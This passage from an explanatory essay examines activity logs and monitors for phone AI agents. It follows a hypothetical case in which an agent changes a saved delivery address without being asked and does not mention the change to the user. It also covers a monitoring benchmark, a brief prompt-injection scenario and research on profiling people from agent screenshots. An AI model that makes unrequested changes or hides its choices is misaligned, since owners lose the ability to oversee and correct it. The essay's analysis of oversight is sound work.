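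Software might read some of the log for the owner. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether a monitor can pick out important choices that an agent made without telling the user, and find the evidence for them. These choices include assumptions the agent made when instructions were incomplete, and departures from what the user asked. A good monitor could notice the changed address at 6:04 on Friday and send the owner an alert, which would be far more useful than an entry in a settings menu. The monitor would have to be accurate, because an owner who received 24 false alarms a month would probably turn it off.

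### Whether the mistake can still be undone

A log only records actions that have already happened. The owner could have corrected the address in seconds on Friday evening, but by Monday the parcel is on the road, and they have to persuade the carrier to redirect it or ask the neighbours at number 41. The owner can still restore the saved address before the next order.

The four requirements combine by multiplication, with each factor standing for the probability that it holds if the earlier ones do:

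**chance of correction = recorded × read in time × recognised × still reversible**

Suppose the phone records 95% of mistakes, the owner reads 30% of the entries in time, recognises 65% of the mistakes they read about, and can undo half of those. The 65% comes from a study, and the other numbers are hypothetical. The log would then lead the owner to correct about 9% of mistakes. Making the record perfect would raise this to 10%, while getting the owner to read 90% of the entries in time would raise it to 28%. Most of the engineering effort in logging goes into the record itself, but with numbers like these the owner gains much more from a timely alert.

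### What a log can do that watching cannot

Defenders of logs could fairly object that this calculation is too strict a test, because it counts only the correction of one particular mistake and logs have other uses.

A log can reveal patterns across tasks. An owner who watches a single order may take an odd choice for an accident, but a month of entries could show that the agent always picks the largest bag of coffee. Repetition also gives the owner more chances to notice a mistake. If someone catches a mistake 39% of the time and the agent makes it in five separate orders, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. That figure is optimistic because it assumes each reading is independent, and a person who found the agent's steps reasonable the first time will probably find them reasonable again. The owner would also need a log that covers all five orders and lists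 what the agent bought, and Google's planned history does neither.

Deterrence is a weaker reason to log what agents do than to log what people do. A child or a colleague who borrows the phone may behave better if they know it keeps a record. A company may also keep its assistant out of apps it doesn't need if millions of owners can see which apps it has opened. But an attacker who puts a prompt injection on a product page is anonymous and loses nothing when a victim's phone records the result. The agent will improve only if its developer uses such records to retrain or restrict it.

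A log could also serve as evidence in a dispute. Google holds users responsible for Gemini's mistakes, and the coffee shop's records will show only that someone signed in to the owner's account and changed the address. A record of the original request would support the owner's claim that they never asked for the change. The log could also count against them by showing that they approved the payment with the wrong address on the page. Either side could rely on the log only if the owner, too, were unable to edit it and it lasted as long as the dispute. A 24-hour history would usually be gone before the parcel arrived. ByteDance promises no step-by-step log in its white paper, so the owner of a Doubao phone would have even less evidence.

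The most convincing reply is that a log helps the owner decide what to allow in future. An owner who sees that an assistant opened a banking app while ordering coffee can take that access away, even if they don't know what it did there and can't reverse it. This requires only the app's name, which Google plans to provide. The owner doesn't have to read the log quickly either, as long as the entry is still there when they look. Google could put its promised switches for individual apps beside the history so that an owner can act on a surprising entry at once.

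### What a useful log would contain

To help with Friday's mistake, a log would need much more than the name of an app. This table shows six kinds of entry and what each could have contained:

| Entry | Friday's order | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Reorder the coffee beans I bought last month", 6:00 p.m. | They didn't ask for a new address |
| Action | Saved address changed from 14 to 41 Mill Road, 6:04 p.m. | What went wrong, and when |
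| Screen before and after | The address page with each number | Whether the written description is accurate, and whether text on the page misled the agent |
| Approval | Payment approved at 6:09 p.m., no separate question about the address | Where the safeguard failed |
| Undo route | The old address, a link to the account page, and the shop's deadline for changes | How to put it right, and how long they have |
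| Lock state | Locked from 6:01 to 6:08 p.m. | Nobody is likely to have made the change by hand |

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study wanted an overview first, with the details within easy reach. A phone agent's log should therefore show what changed on the top line ("Delivery address: 14 → 41 Mill Road") and hide the taps until the user asks for them.

The participants also valued seeing the agent's assumptions, which two of them used to find errors, and wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. If the agent had entered number 41 because it couldn't read the old address, noting this in the log would give the owner a reason to check.

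Some of these entries are easy to produce. Android can detect when the phone is locked and capture the agent's screens, and the assistant has the original instruction. Describing the action is harder, because a tap on "Save" doesn't show that an address has changed. Another AI model could interpret the screens, but it might misread the number just as the agent did. An agent that uses an app's programmed actions, such as Apple's app intents, avoids this problem. The app receives the new address with a named request to change it, and the phone can copy both into the log.

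The app would often also have to provide the way to undo a change. Only the shop knows how long it accepts changes, and only its app can offer a button that restores the old address. If the app provides neither the deadline nor the button, the log could at least keep the old address so that the owner doesn't have to remember it.

### What stored screenshots give away

Screenshots are the best way to check a written log, but they are also the part of the log that poses the greatest privacy risk. A single screenshot of a shop's account page can show the user's name, address, past purchases and part of a card number, along with a notification about a medical appointment.

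In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI model could learn from a phone agent's screenshots. They invented 50 people, each with 25 private attributes covering identity, social life, habits, health and money. They then recorded agents doing tasks in 16 apps and inserted 2,960 pieces of private information into the screenshots where it would normally appear. These places included order records, chats, and parts of the screen outside the app, such as the status bar and notifications.

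The models extracted up to 82.5% of the information that was directly visible. In about 70% of cases, they also successfully combined clues from several screens into a profile of the person. A pharmacy's app icon, weekday deliveries at noon and a message about school fees may each seem harmless, but together they suggest a good deal about someone's health, work and family.

The people in the study were fictional, and it concerned screenshots sent to a cloud service while the agent works. The attacker in its scenario is the company that runs the AI model, or someone else who gains access to the data. A log kept on the phone, encrypted and behind a PIN, would be much safer from them, but it would create other risks. A thief who learned the PIN, or a controlling partner who already knew it, could look through weeks of the owner's life in one place, including activity in apps where the owner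 had since deleted everything.

Even if the owner's log is short, someone else may have a longer one. Cen and colleagues note that cloud AI services may retain such data for up to 30 days by default, and sometimes longer, to monitor for abuse. They don't single out Google's service, but an agent's maker could hold a month of detailed pictures while the phone's owner can see one day of app names.

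One remedy is to hide private details that the task doesn't need. When the researchers masked these parts of the screen before sending it to the cloud, successful profiling fell by up to 58%, while the agents' performance fell by about 8%. The same method would suit a log, which could blur the notification about the medical appointment. The delivery address would stay readable because it is part of the task, and hiding it would remove the evidence of Friday's mistake.

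Another remedy is to keep detailed records for less time, as Google already does in its log for Private Compute Core. The "Limited" setting keeps a selection of data for up to three days, while the "Detailed" setting keeps everything for up to 12 hours and comes with a warning that the contents may be sensitive. Each holds at most 100 megabytes. That log doesn't record agents' actions, but if one for agents followed the same rules, the limited version could still hold Friday's change on Monday morning, 63 hours later, while the detailed version would have deleted it by Saturday morning.

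The 100-megabyte size limit could also matter. A task of 18 actions needs 19 screenshots, because the screenshot after one action also serves as the one before the next. The Doubao phone's screenshots are reportedly 250 kilobytes each, so such a task would take up about 4.75 megabytes. Ten of these tasks a day would reach the limit in just over two days, so Friday's screenshots could be gone by Monday.

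Most of those pictures would show scrolling. If the phone kept screenshots only for actions that changed something important, and each task had two such actions, it would need four pictures per task, or 10 megabytes a day. The same space would then hold ten days of screenshots, and they would expose far less of the owner's private life. But the phone would have to recognise which actions were important, the same judgement an agent makes when deciding whether to ask for approval. An agent that failed to see that the new address mattered might therefore neither ask for approval nor keep a screenshot, unless separate software chose what to record.
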